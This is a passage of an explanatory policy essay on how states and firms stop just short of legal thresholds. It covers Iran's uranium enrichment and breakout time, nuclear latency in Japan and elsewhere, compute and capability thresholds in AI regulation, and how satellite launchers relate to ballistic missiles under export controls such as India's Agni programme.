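# Stopping just short of a ban: how states and firms prepare prohibited capabilities, and what it means for AI thresholds

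## What it means to stop just short of a line

Staged acquisition means building the permitted parts of a restricted capability first and the last part late or never. The best-known current case is Iran's uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent U-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors usually run on 3 to 5 percent, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020); anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade normally means at least 90. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes that level as a short technical step from 90. The stockpile figure is old, because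 inspectors have been unable to verify it since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025.

The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the news agency that this uranium could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but that this does not mean Iran has one. A ban has to set a point where the forbidden thing begins, and anyone who stays below that point keeps whatever they have built on the way. The same is true of bans on rockets, warships, consumer products and, more recently, AI models.

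### Latency, hedging and breakout

Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of nuclear weapons, but it applies well to other fields. A precursor is a permitted material, product, skill or system that provides part of what a restricted capability requires. Reactor fuel is a precursor, and so are the enrichment plant and the engineers who run it. The final step is the work still needed to get from the precursor to the restricted capability.

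Latency means lacking a capability but being able to complete it within a known time. For nuclear weapons, Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has a working plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium, the other bomb material. By their count, 32 states have met that test at some time. Ten of them are or were nuclear-armed, another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one.

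Hedging means deliberately keeping latency as an option. *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, a journal article on whether Iran is hedging, calls this "nuclear latency with intent". Intent is hard to establish because the plant looks much the same with or without it. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* therefore considers how a government describes its programme and conducts its diplomacy, as well as the technical evidence. It concludes that the evidence supports a diagnosis of hedging, though Iran's domestic politics complicate that diagnosis. Whitlark and Mehta doubt that outsiders can ever be certain of a state's intentions, which may also change. They find that alliances, long rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. That is a reason to be wary when a state says its programme is for energy, but a statistical pattern across countries can't establish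 what any one of them intends.

Not everyone regards latency as a threat. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, points out that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could all build a bomb quickly, yet few if any foreign observers believe they are trying to. He asks whether such states can gain leverage merely from being able to build one. If they can, a state might get what it wants without ever taking the final step.

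Breakout time is the time from the decision to take the final step until the capability exists. Nuclear analysts usually measure a shorter period. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* defines breakout as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, which analysts often set at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that the country would still have to design and build an explosive device. A published breakout estimate of a few weeks therefore covers only the material. Every country has a breakout time on this definition, even one with no nuclear industry, so the figure is informative only when it is short.

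### Complying, avoiding and evading

Two parties can stop equally far short of a line for quite different reasons. Honest compliance means following the rule in a way that serves its purpose, while avoidance means following the letter of the rule but defeating its purpose. Evasion means breaking the rule, usually in secret, as a state does when it hides an enrichment plant after promising to declare them all.

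Lawyers call the unclear ground between avoidance and evasion "avoision". In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the term to the European Union's AI Act. They list only manoeuvres that comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent in some way, and make economic sense for the firm. Although they too place avoision between avoidance and evasion, their first condition requires lawful conduct, so everything on their list counts as avoidance in the sense just given.

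In one of Yew and colleagues' older examples, Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. In another, several defendants argued that American patent law's court-made exemption for experimental use covered their money-making work, and lost. The patent cases show that a judge can find infringement in what a firm's lawyers call avoidance, and Yew and colleagues concede that courts may yet reject some of the manoeuvres they describe. Legislatures can also rule out such manoeuvres in advance with an anti-avoidance rule, under which courts judge conduct by its substance, purpose or combined effect, whatever its form.

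In mid-2025, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision by AI companies under the AI Act, which was still coming into force, and they relied on precedents from other fields. Their paper is best read as a catalogue of what a cost-minimising firm could try.

But a party that stays below a line is not necessarily suspect, since stopping short is often what the rule-maker wanted. American law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a manufacturer who gets down to 90 has done what Congress asked. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and makes access to precursors part of the agreement. As Whitlark and Mehta explain, it rests on the right of states without nuclear weapons to pursue peaceful nuclear technology, and it obliges the armed states to help them. In the 1960s forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed countries, but many states reversed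 course, held back or hedged. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives most of the credit to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged them to forgo the weapons or restrain their existing programmes. For someone trying to prevent nuclear war, a hedging state is worse than one with no interest in the bomb but much better than one that has it. Levite warns that some of these states may later abandon their restraint.

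Stopping short of a line becomes a problem when the remaining gap is small, when the party can close it quickly, or when the thing below the line is harmless only on paper. One of these conditions can hold without the others. A toy with 99 parts per million of lead is just under its limit, but the small gap doesn't matter because nobody intends to add more lead. For uranium enriched to 60 percent, the small gap matters a great deal because the owner may want to enrich it further and could do so quickly. A gap can also take little work to close but a long time, if the last component takes years to obtain, and other countries then have time to react.

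In the "only on paper" condition, the party has no final step left to take because it already has what the rule was meant to cover. Most risks rise gradually, but a legal line falls at a single point, so something just below the line may be nearly as dangerous as something just above it.

### Bans and triggers

A group of academics wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) at the request of California's governor. The report defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value, so that those who exceed the value face more regulatory scrutiny than those below it. Its AI example is the amount of computation used to train a model, compared with a value such as 10^26 operations.

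The definition fits some of their examples better than others. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve but can keep operating. The lead limit for toys fits less well, because a maker may not sell a toy that exceeds it. Both fit a slightly broader definition, in which a threshold is any measured quantity or described ability at which a rule begins to forbid something or to impose duties. A ban forbids crossing the threshold, while a trigger lets a party cross if it takes on the added duties.

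Triggers often leave people out on purpose. An American business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act because lawmakers did not want to overload small firms with paperwork. A shop that simply earns $480,000 is not gaming the rule, though one that splits itself in two to stay under the limit probably is.

Most of the AI thresholds now in force are triggers. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack, among other duties, and may then carry on. This changes what a developer gains by stopping short. A state banned from having nuclear weapons can lawfully come close only by acquiring the capability in stages. An AI company facing a trigger can build the more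 powerful model whenever it likes if it accepts the duties, so a company that stays below the threshold is usually avoiding those duties rather than preparing a prohibited capability.

Avoiding the duty may still be worthwhile for a firm. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the Act could cost as much as €400,000, and fines under the Act can reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue. High compliance costs push a firm to escape the rules lawfully, since breaking them risks a large fine. For a company that spends many millions on a single model, €400,000 is a small sum, and delay, disclosure and outside attention may well matter more. The public loses information when a firm stays just under the line, because its model may be about as risky as one just over it and nobody is required to check.

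Some proposals look more like bans. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes schemes with a second, higher line beyond which nobody may train a model, with narrow exceptions such as an international safety consortium. It also describes a 2024 proposal that would require developers of the largest models to get a permit before they start. A permit requirement is formally a trigger, but it works as a ban for a developer who can't get the permit, and the incentives then start to resemble those in the nuclear case.

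### Why AI rules count arithmetic

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters start out more or less random, so the output is nonsense. In the main phase of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has absorbed a good deal of general knowledge. The developer then refines it, for example by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning), rewarding answers that people prefer, or teaching it to use other software.

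Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The EU's figure is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations every second without pause would need about 317 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

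A developer can calculate the total before training begins. A rule of thumb for the usual kind of language model is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. By that rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European line.

Lawmakers count arithmetic operations as a proxy for a model's abilities, which are much harder to measure. The link rests on scaling laws: as compute, data and parameters grow, the model's prediction error falls smoothly and fairly predictably. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of simple sums until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some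 researchers dispute such jumps and blame all-or-nothing scoring. The dispute may matter less to regulators than it seems, because in many dangerous tasks only complete success counts.

Compute has serious faults as a stand-in for capability. Better algorithms keep reducing the amount of compute that a given ability requires. The same article cites research finding that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, 10^25 operations would achieve what had once taken 1.6 × 10^26, so a line fixed in FLOP would admit increasingly capable models. Some small models are also worrying. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

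The fault that matters most for staged acquisition concerns improvements made after pre-training. When the article appeared, many of the available methods improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have, while using far less compute than pre-training. This is probably the closest AI comes to uranium at 60 percent, because most of the work is done and a little more compute can make the model much more capable while barely raising the total. For reasons like this, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and would keep it, if at all, as an easy first filter for picking out developers who deserve a closer look.

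The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, which triggers stronger safeguards or a halt when a model has a specified ability, such as giving an untrained person substantial help towards a biological weapon. AI companies use these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies that describe what they will do when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is much closer to the actual worry than a compute threshold, but developers can't check it as early. They can estimate compute while drawing up the budget, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

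Stopping short takes a different form with each kind of line. A developer can plan to land just under a compute threshold, much as a carmaker chooses an engine size. It can't easily aim just under a described ability, because nobody knows how capable the model is until someone tests it. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do, so a half-hearted test gives a lower score. Outsiders can repeat the test if the company gives them access to the model. Otherwise, the company that would bear the duties also controls the measurement.

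## Uranium enrichment: doing most of the work before the line

Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample to a fraction of a percent, far more precisely than anyone can measure an AI model's abilities. Even so, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains no enrichment limit. Its prohibition begins at the weapon itself, and a state can do nearly all the work of making bomb material before reaching that point.

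### What the treaty forbids and what it protects

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out its ban in Article II. States without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear explosives, or seek or receive help in making them. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided the state complies with Article II.

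Enrichment falls between the two articles because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators keep enriching the uranium. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so it is unclear how early in that process a state breaks its promise. In 1968 William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Senate that on the American reading, enriching or stockpiling uranium would not breach Article II if the programme was peaceful and under inspection. Building a prototype device would, and so would making parts that have no other use. Evidence that a state's purpose was a bomb would also count against it. On that reading Article II works partly as an anti-avoidance rule, but somebody has to prove the purpose, and an enrichment plant alone is weak evidence of it.

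Article III of the NPT requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The safeguards must not hamper the state's economic or technological development. The NPT therefore bans the weapon, while the material that leads up to it triggers safeguards. A state may enrich as much uranium as it likes, to any level, if it declares the material and lets inspectors in.

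Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but the treaty does not require it to give up what it built as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

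Many governments have commercial reasons to enrich uranium. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, and other countries are considering building their own plants to protect themselves against a supply shock. A plant built for that reason still gives its owner latency.

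### Where the work falls

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent U-235, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Almost all the rest is U-238, and enrichment mostly means removing it. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235, and loses none of the seven, it has to remove 860 atoms of U-238 to reach 5 percent. Getting from 5 to 20 percent means removing another 105, from 20 to 60 percent about 23, and from 60 to 90 percent about four.

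Real plants do lose some U-235, and removing an atom does not always take the same effort, so engineers use a better measure called separative work. The textbook method assigns each kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on x, the fraction of it that is U-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

An even mixture of the two isotopes has a value of zero, and the value rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

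SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here F, P and W are the masses of the feed, the product and the waste, known as tails, and f, p and w are the fractions of U-235 in each. SWU stands for separative work units. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and U-235, so F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w. Together these give F/P = (p − w)/(f − w).

Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes about 71 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, assuming tails of 0.3 percent. Producing one kilogram at 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent requires 0.897/0.00411, or about 218 kilograms of feed, and 193 separative work units (SWU). Enriched only to 5 percent, the same feed yields 19.1 kilograms of product and 199.2 kilograms of tails. The separative values per kilogram are 2.65 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so reaching 5 percent takes 19.1 × 2.65 + 199.2 × 5.77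 − 218.2 × 4.87, or about 137 SWU.

| Enrichment | Uranium remaining (kg) | Work done (SWU) | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 19.1 | 137 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 193 | 100% |

The assumption about tails makes little difference. With tails of 0.2 percent, the share is 73 percent at 5 percent enrichment, 91 percent at 20 percent and 98 percent at 60 percent.

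Half of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches about 2.2 percent, which is less than most power reactors need. Nine-tenths is done at 20 percent, the conventional boundary of highly enriched uranium, and 98 percent is done at 60 percent, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90. A threshold's position on the scale therefore doesn't show how much of the work comes before it. These shares apply to each kilogram, so a laboratory with a few grams at 60 percent has done 98 percent of the work on those grams but has nothing like a bomb. For this reason, a limit on enrichment also needs a limit on quantity.

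### The 2015 deal: buying time

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, combined several limits. Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the uranium compound that centrifuges process, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. It would enrich with just over 5,000 first-generation centrifuges, out of the roughly 19,000 centrifuges it had installed. The other parties lifted sanctions in return. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time would rise from two or three months to about a year.

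The cap on the enrichment level would have added little delay on its own because, by the formula above, enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes 64 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The cap on the stock mattered more. If Iran had enriched its entire permitted stock to 90 percent, it would have had less than 8 kilograms, about a third of the 25 that analysts often assume for one bomb. It would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, including the early enrichment that takes most of the work, with about a quarter of its centrifuges.

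A year's warning is useful only if someone notices when the year starts. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes hundreds of inspections a year, totaling more than 1,000 person-days, not counting the stricter checks the deal added.

The deal's opponents objected that it was temporary and did not cover Iran's missiles. The limit on centrifuges was due to expire after ten years and the limits on the uranium stockpile and enrichment level after fifteen, while Iran kept its plants and experts throughout. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps, arguing that the deal allowed it to respond when another party stopped meeting its commitments. It enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. By July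 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

### What Iran says and what its critics say

Iran has always maintained that its programme is peaceful and that it has a right to enrich. Enriching to 60 percent broke a limit in the 2015 deal, but the NPT sets no such limit. Even 90 percent uranium has a use other than bombs. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and the NPT does not forbid other states from building something similar. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (2026) that in November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official, said Iran might enrich to 90 percent for nuclear propulsion, though he was not announcing a government decision.

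The critics argue that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is of no use for its nuclear power. The country's only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, the Associated Press reports. The IAEA and Western governments also say that Iran ran an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003.

Iran's secrecy is a separate complaint, and legally a stronger one. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts the IAEA's investigation, over more than two decades, of nuclear material, sites and activities that Iran did not declare. Enriching openly under inspection is at most avoidance, while hiding material is evasion. Iran has done both, so its defenders and critics can each cite real conduct without addressing the other's argument.

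### From bombing to a loss of sight

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* had warned that Iran would probably respond to a censure by stepping up its nuclear work or cooperating less, at a time when Iranian officials were openly debating the value of a nuclear deterrent.

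On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined in, and over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at those plants.

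Iran responded with a law suspending voluntary cooperation with the IAEA. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, by an anonymous Tehran analyst, describes the break with inspectors as both a defence against attack and an offensive strategy. On 27 February 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching. The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields.

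In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA singles out the Isfahan plant that Iran declared just before the first war. According to Reuters, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex. Rafael Grossi said in March that his agency thinks a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is stored in that complex. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but by November they had not done so for 17 months.

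Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, but it reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allow. It also worries about leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, has said that inspectors will stay out of the bombed sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. He suggested that requests for access might be a way to find out how well American bombs had worked. The argument is self-serving, but a government threatened with more bombing does have reason to guard such information. Stephen N R notes that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb.

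The bombing mainly destroyed Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. But Iran had already done 98 percent of the separative work needed to bring its 60 percent stock to weapons grade, and finishing the rest would take a small fraction of the capacity it lost. One plant at an unknown location therefore matters more than its size would suggest. The strikes may well have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also left outsiders unable to estimate it, because no outsider now knows the size of the stock or the number of working centrifuges.

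### From material to a weapon

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Fuhrmann divides the work of getting a bomb into three tasks: obtaining the fissile material, turning it into an explosive device, and fitting the device to a delivery system. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest. Only seven of the eighteen countries that have tried to develop centrifuges succeeded, and they took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. Iran took 21. Analysts therefore have good reason to watch enrichment more closely than anything else.

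A government in a hurry can still fail at the remaining tasks. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear device by the following April. Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building up its nuclear infrastructure, but the programme failed, and Iraq lost the war before the deadline. Iran may be better placed, because its past weapons work would still be useful and its space rockets provide some of the technology for a missile. The time it would need is much harder to estimate than its enrichment time was, because design work does not require a large plant or produce a stockpile that inspectors can weigh.

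### Japan: close to a bomb and trusted

Japan is at least as capable as Iran. It has an enrichment plant, advanced industry and more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Fuhrmann cites a 1999 judgement by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could build at least a crude device within a year. Other analysts think two years is more likely, and some say less than six months. Yet few foreign observers suspect Japan of trying to build one.

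Japan has ratified the NPT, and the IAEA inspects its facilities. It also has an American security guarantee, which gives it less reason to want a bomb and which it could lose by building one. None of this removes Japan's nuclear latency, and Japanese leaders have sometimes used it. According to SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk Fuhrmann gave in a Pentagon-sponsored series, Japan has signalled that it could start making nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile landed on its soil. This signalling is a form of hedging, and Japan's allies tolerate it.

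Inspection would probably let other governments learn early that Japan had started building a bomb, though it would not lengthen the time Japan needed. They can tolerate an inspected country being this close to a bomb because they would see it start to build one. Iran was also close while under inspection, until June 2025. It may be further away now, but its rivals can't see how close it is, and they are more alarmed than before.

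### What latency has gained and cost

Two countries are too few to show whether latency benefits a state. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) set out to list every enrichment and reprocessing plant in the world from 1939 to 2012 (reprocessing means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel). It documented 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta later counted 32 countries. Twenty-two of the 31 countries built at least one plant with a military purpose, by a definition that includes any plant the armed forces helped to build or run. So at least twelve countries built such a plant and never acquired a bomb. Twenty-one of the 31 built at least one plant in secret.

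Counts of latent nuclear states depend heavily on the definition. Fuhrmann and Tkach include laboratory-scale plants, so Algeria and Romania qualify with one facility each. Earlier estimates ranged from five, counting only states with large fuel plants, to as many as 69, counting every state with a civil nuclear programme. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls it clearly misleading to say, as Greenpeace did in 2005, that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months.

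Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 to see whether latency was related to one country starting a military dispute with the other. A latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target, with other factors held at their averages. Latent countries also appeared 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for active weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings preliminary and warn that correlation does not establish causation. Countries able to build such plants may be targeted less often for other reasons.

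Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using a different research design, they found that latent states were no less likely to be targets in violent disputes and that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. They wrote that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and they expected it to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal. Events have matched that expectation, although the deal had collapsed by the time the bombing began, and Iran's enemies had other quarrels with Iran.

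Two careful studies with overlapping subjects reached conflicting results, which suggests that the average effect is small or fragile. Fuhrmann later argued that whether latency deters is not a yes-or-no question, because it deters only under certain conditions. A latent state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, or to build and use one during a long war. It can also keep its rivals guessing about whether it already has one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, openly made such a threat when he said that whether his country had to start producing a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".

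A threat to build a bomb can fail because an attacker may win the war, or destroy the nuclear plants, before the bomb is ready. Building a bomb is also so costly that nobody believes a state would do it over something minor. Japan's latency was irrelevant, for example, when Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace in 2006. Latency can also provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking a rival's nuclear plants.

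Fuhrmann concludes that latency helps most when a state has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its rivals know about, when the stakes are high, and when it shows restraint by accepting inspections and avoiding work that only a weapon would need. Restraint matters because threatening to build a bomb if attacked won't deter a rival that expects the state to build one anyway. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) argues that a moderate level of latency is best for bargaining with Washington, because a state with too little has nothing to trade and one with too much struggles to convince others that it will stop. Fuhrmann is more optimistic that even an advanced state can reassure others, and Japan's example supports his view.

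*Reaping Rewards* (2024), a later chapter of the same book, tests how becoming latent affects fatal military disputes, international crises, other countries' foreign policies and American troop deployments. The book also includes twenty case studies. Overall, it finds that latency improves deterrence and brings influence, but also sets off conflicts and arms races. According to SMA, adversaries tend to adopt friendlier policies towards states with restrained programmes, while states actively pursuing a weapon meet entrenched opposition and risk strikes on their plants.

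Attacks on Iran by Israel and the United States have since cast doubt on part of this theory. Fuhrmann expected enrichment plants to make a preventive attack less attractive, because such programmes are usually spread over many sites, sometimes deep underground, and because bombing a working plant could scatter radioactive material. His argument that knowledge survives bombing and that a state can rebuild within a few years is stronger. Iran's record on restraint was mixed. It had signed the NPT and professed peaceful aims, but it had also built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which had no evident civilian use. A lack of restraint can explain the attacks only if someone defines restraint beforehand, as Fuhrmann does for his statistics, because otherwise the same explanation could fit any state that gets attacked. Even then, a government deciding how close to come to a bomb cannot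 rely on that definition, because its rivals will apply their own.

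## Rockets, warships and missile stages: lawful products that can be converted

A state with a nuclear bomb still has to deliver it. Over long distances the usual means is a ballistic missile, which fires its engines for the first few minutes and then coasts to its target. A rocket that launches satellites works in nearly the same way, and almost every government accepts satellite launchers as legitimate. A state can therefore develop very large rockets in the open.

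A space launcher is a finished product with a use of its own, unlike uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is unfinished weapons-grade uranium. Making a missile from a launcher means converting it, and how hard that is depends a good deal on whether the designers planned for it. Outsiders often learn whether they did only afterwards.

### What a launcher lacks

Satellite launchers and long-range missiles both need powerful engines, guidance, light but strong structures, and staging, which means dropping empty sections in flight so that the remaining engines have less to push. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of The CNS Missile and SLV Launch Databases* gives this overlap as the reason launchers cause concern. Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), wrote the commentary *Iran’s Satellite Launch* about a failed launch in January 2019.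 He accepts the overlap but sets out what a long-range missile needs that a launcher lacks.

A warhead has to come back through the atmosphere at several kilometres a second, so it needs a casing that can survive the heat and forces of re-entry. A satellite launch doesn't test one, because the satellite stays in space. A missile also has to climb higher than a satellite launcher to get its full range, so its upper stages need more thrust. A launcher does well with weak upper-stage engines that burn for a long time.

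Military readiness is the least visible difference between space launchers and missiles. Engineers can spend weeks preparing a launcher at a known site and wait for good weather. A missile has to work at short notice in any conditions, possibly while an enemy is searching for it, so armies hide their missiles or move them on trucks. Elleman thinks a missile needs at least a dozen test flights before it is ready for combat.

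A state can finish enriching uranium inside a building, but foreign radars and satellites would notice if it flew a large missile a dozen times. A government in a hurry, however, may make fewer test flights and accept a less reliable weapon. North Korea declared its nuclear force complete in November 2017 after a single flight of what was then its largest missile.

### 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres

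The main international rule on rockets applies to exports. Seven Western countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is an informal arrangement with no means of enforcement, and it does not limit what a country builds for itself. Category I, the most sensitive class of goods in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), includes any complete rocket that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. The annex lists satellite launchers and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments up and let them fall back, alongside ballistic missiles.

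According to a handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, members of the regime apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I exports. The handbook also quotes an assurance that the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes, provided they could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any rocket that can orbit a useful satellite could also help deliver these weapons, so the assurance offers little to a country that wants to buy such a rocket.

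The line is less definite than its round numbers suggest, because a rocket can trade payload for range. In the simplest textbook model, which ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, a rocket's final speed is

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass once the fuel is gone. Over short distances the greatest range is about v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take an imaginary rocket with 1,000 kilograms of structure, 2,100 kilograms of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With a payload of 1,000 kilograms, its mass falls from 4,100 to 2,000 kilograms, so it reaches about 1,650 metres per second and flies about 280 kilometres. With 500 kilograms on board it reaches about 2,010 metres per second and flies about 410.

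A seller could not bring this rocket under the threshold by describing it as a one-tonne, 280-kilometre model, because the annex requires governments to take account of the trade-off between range and payload. They measure maximum range, with full tanks and the best trajectory, regardless of any operating restriction the owner promises to observe. A rocket that can fly 300 kilometres only with a lighter payload falls into Category II, which is controlled less strictly. A similar anti-avoidance rule applies to parts. A system that contains a Category I item generally counts as Category I itself, unless nobody could remove or copy the item.

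### India's Agni

The best evidence that satellite launchers can become missiles comes from India, which tested the Agni on 22 May 1989. *India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989) called India the first country to test a strategic missile derived from a civilian space programme. The Agni had the same first stage as the SLV-3, India's first satellite launcher. That stage held nine tons of solid fuel, and India had no other booster of that size. Indian sources said the Agni's second stage was a shortened Prithvi, a short-range military missile, so the Agni was only partly a converted launcher.

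Foreign space agencies had helped India a great deal. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, later the Agni's chief designer, trained in the United States in 1963–64 and visited the centres where NASA had conceived and was flying the Scout, a small satellite launcher. NASA later sent India unclassified reports on the Scout's design. The SLV-3 was virtually identical, with a length of 23 metres, four solid-fuel stages and room for a 40-kilogram satellite. West Germany's aerospace agency tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in a wind tunnel in 1974–75, and later taught Indian engineers about guidance and the composite materials used in nozzles and nose cones.

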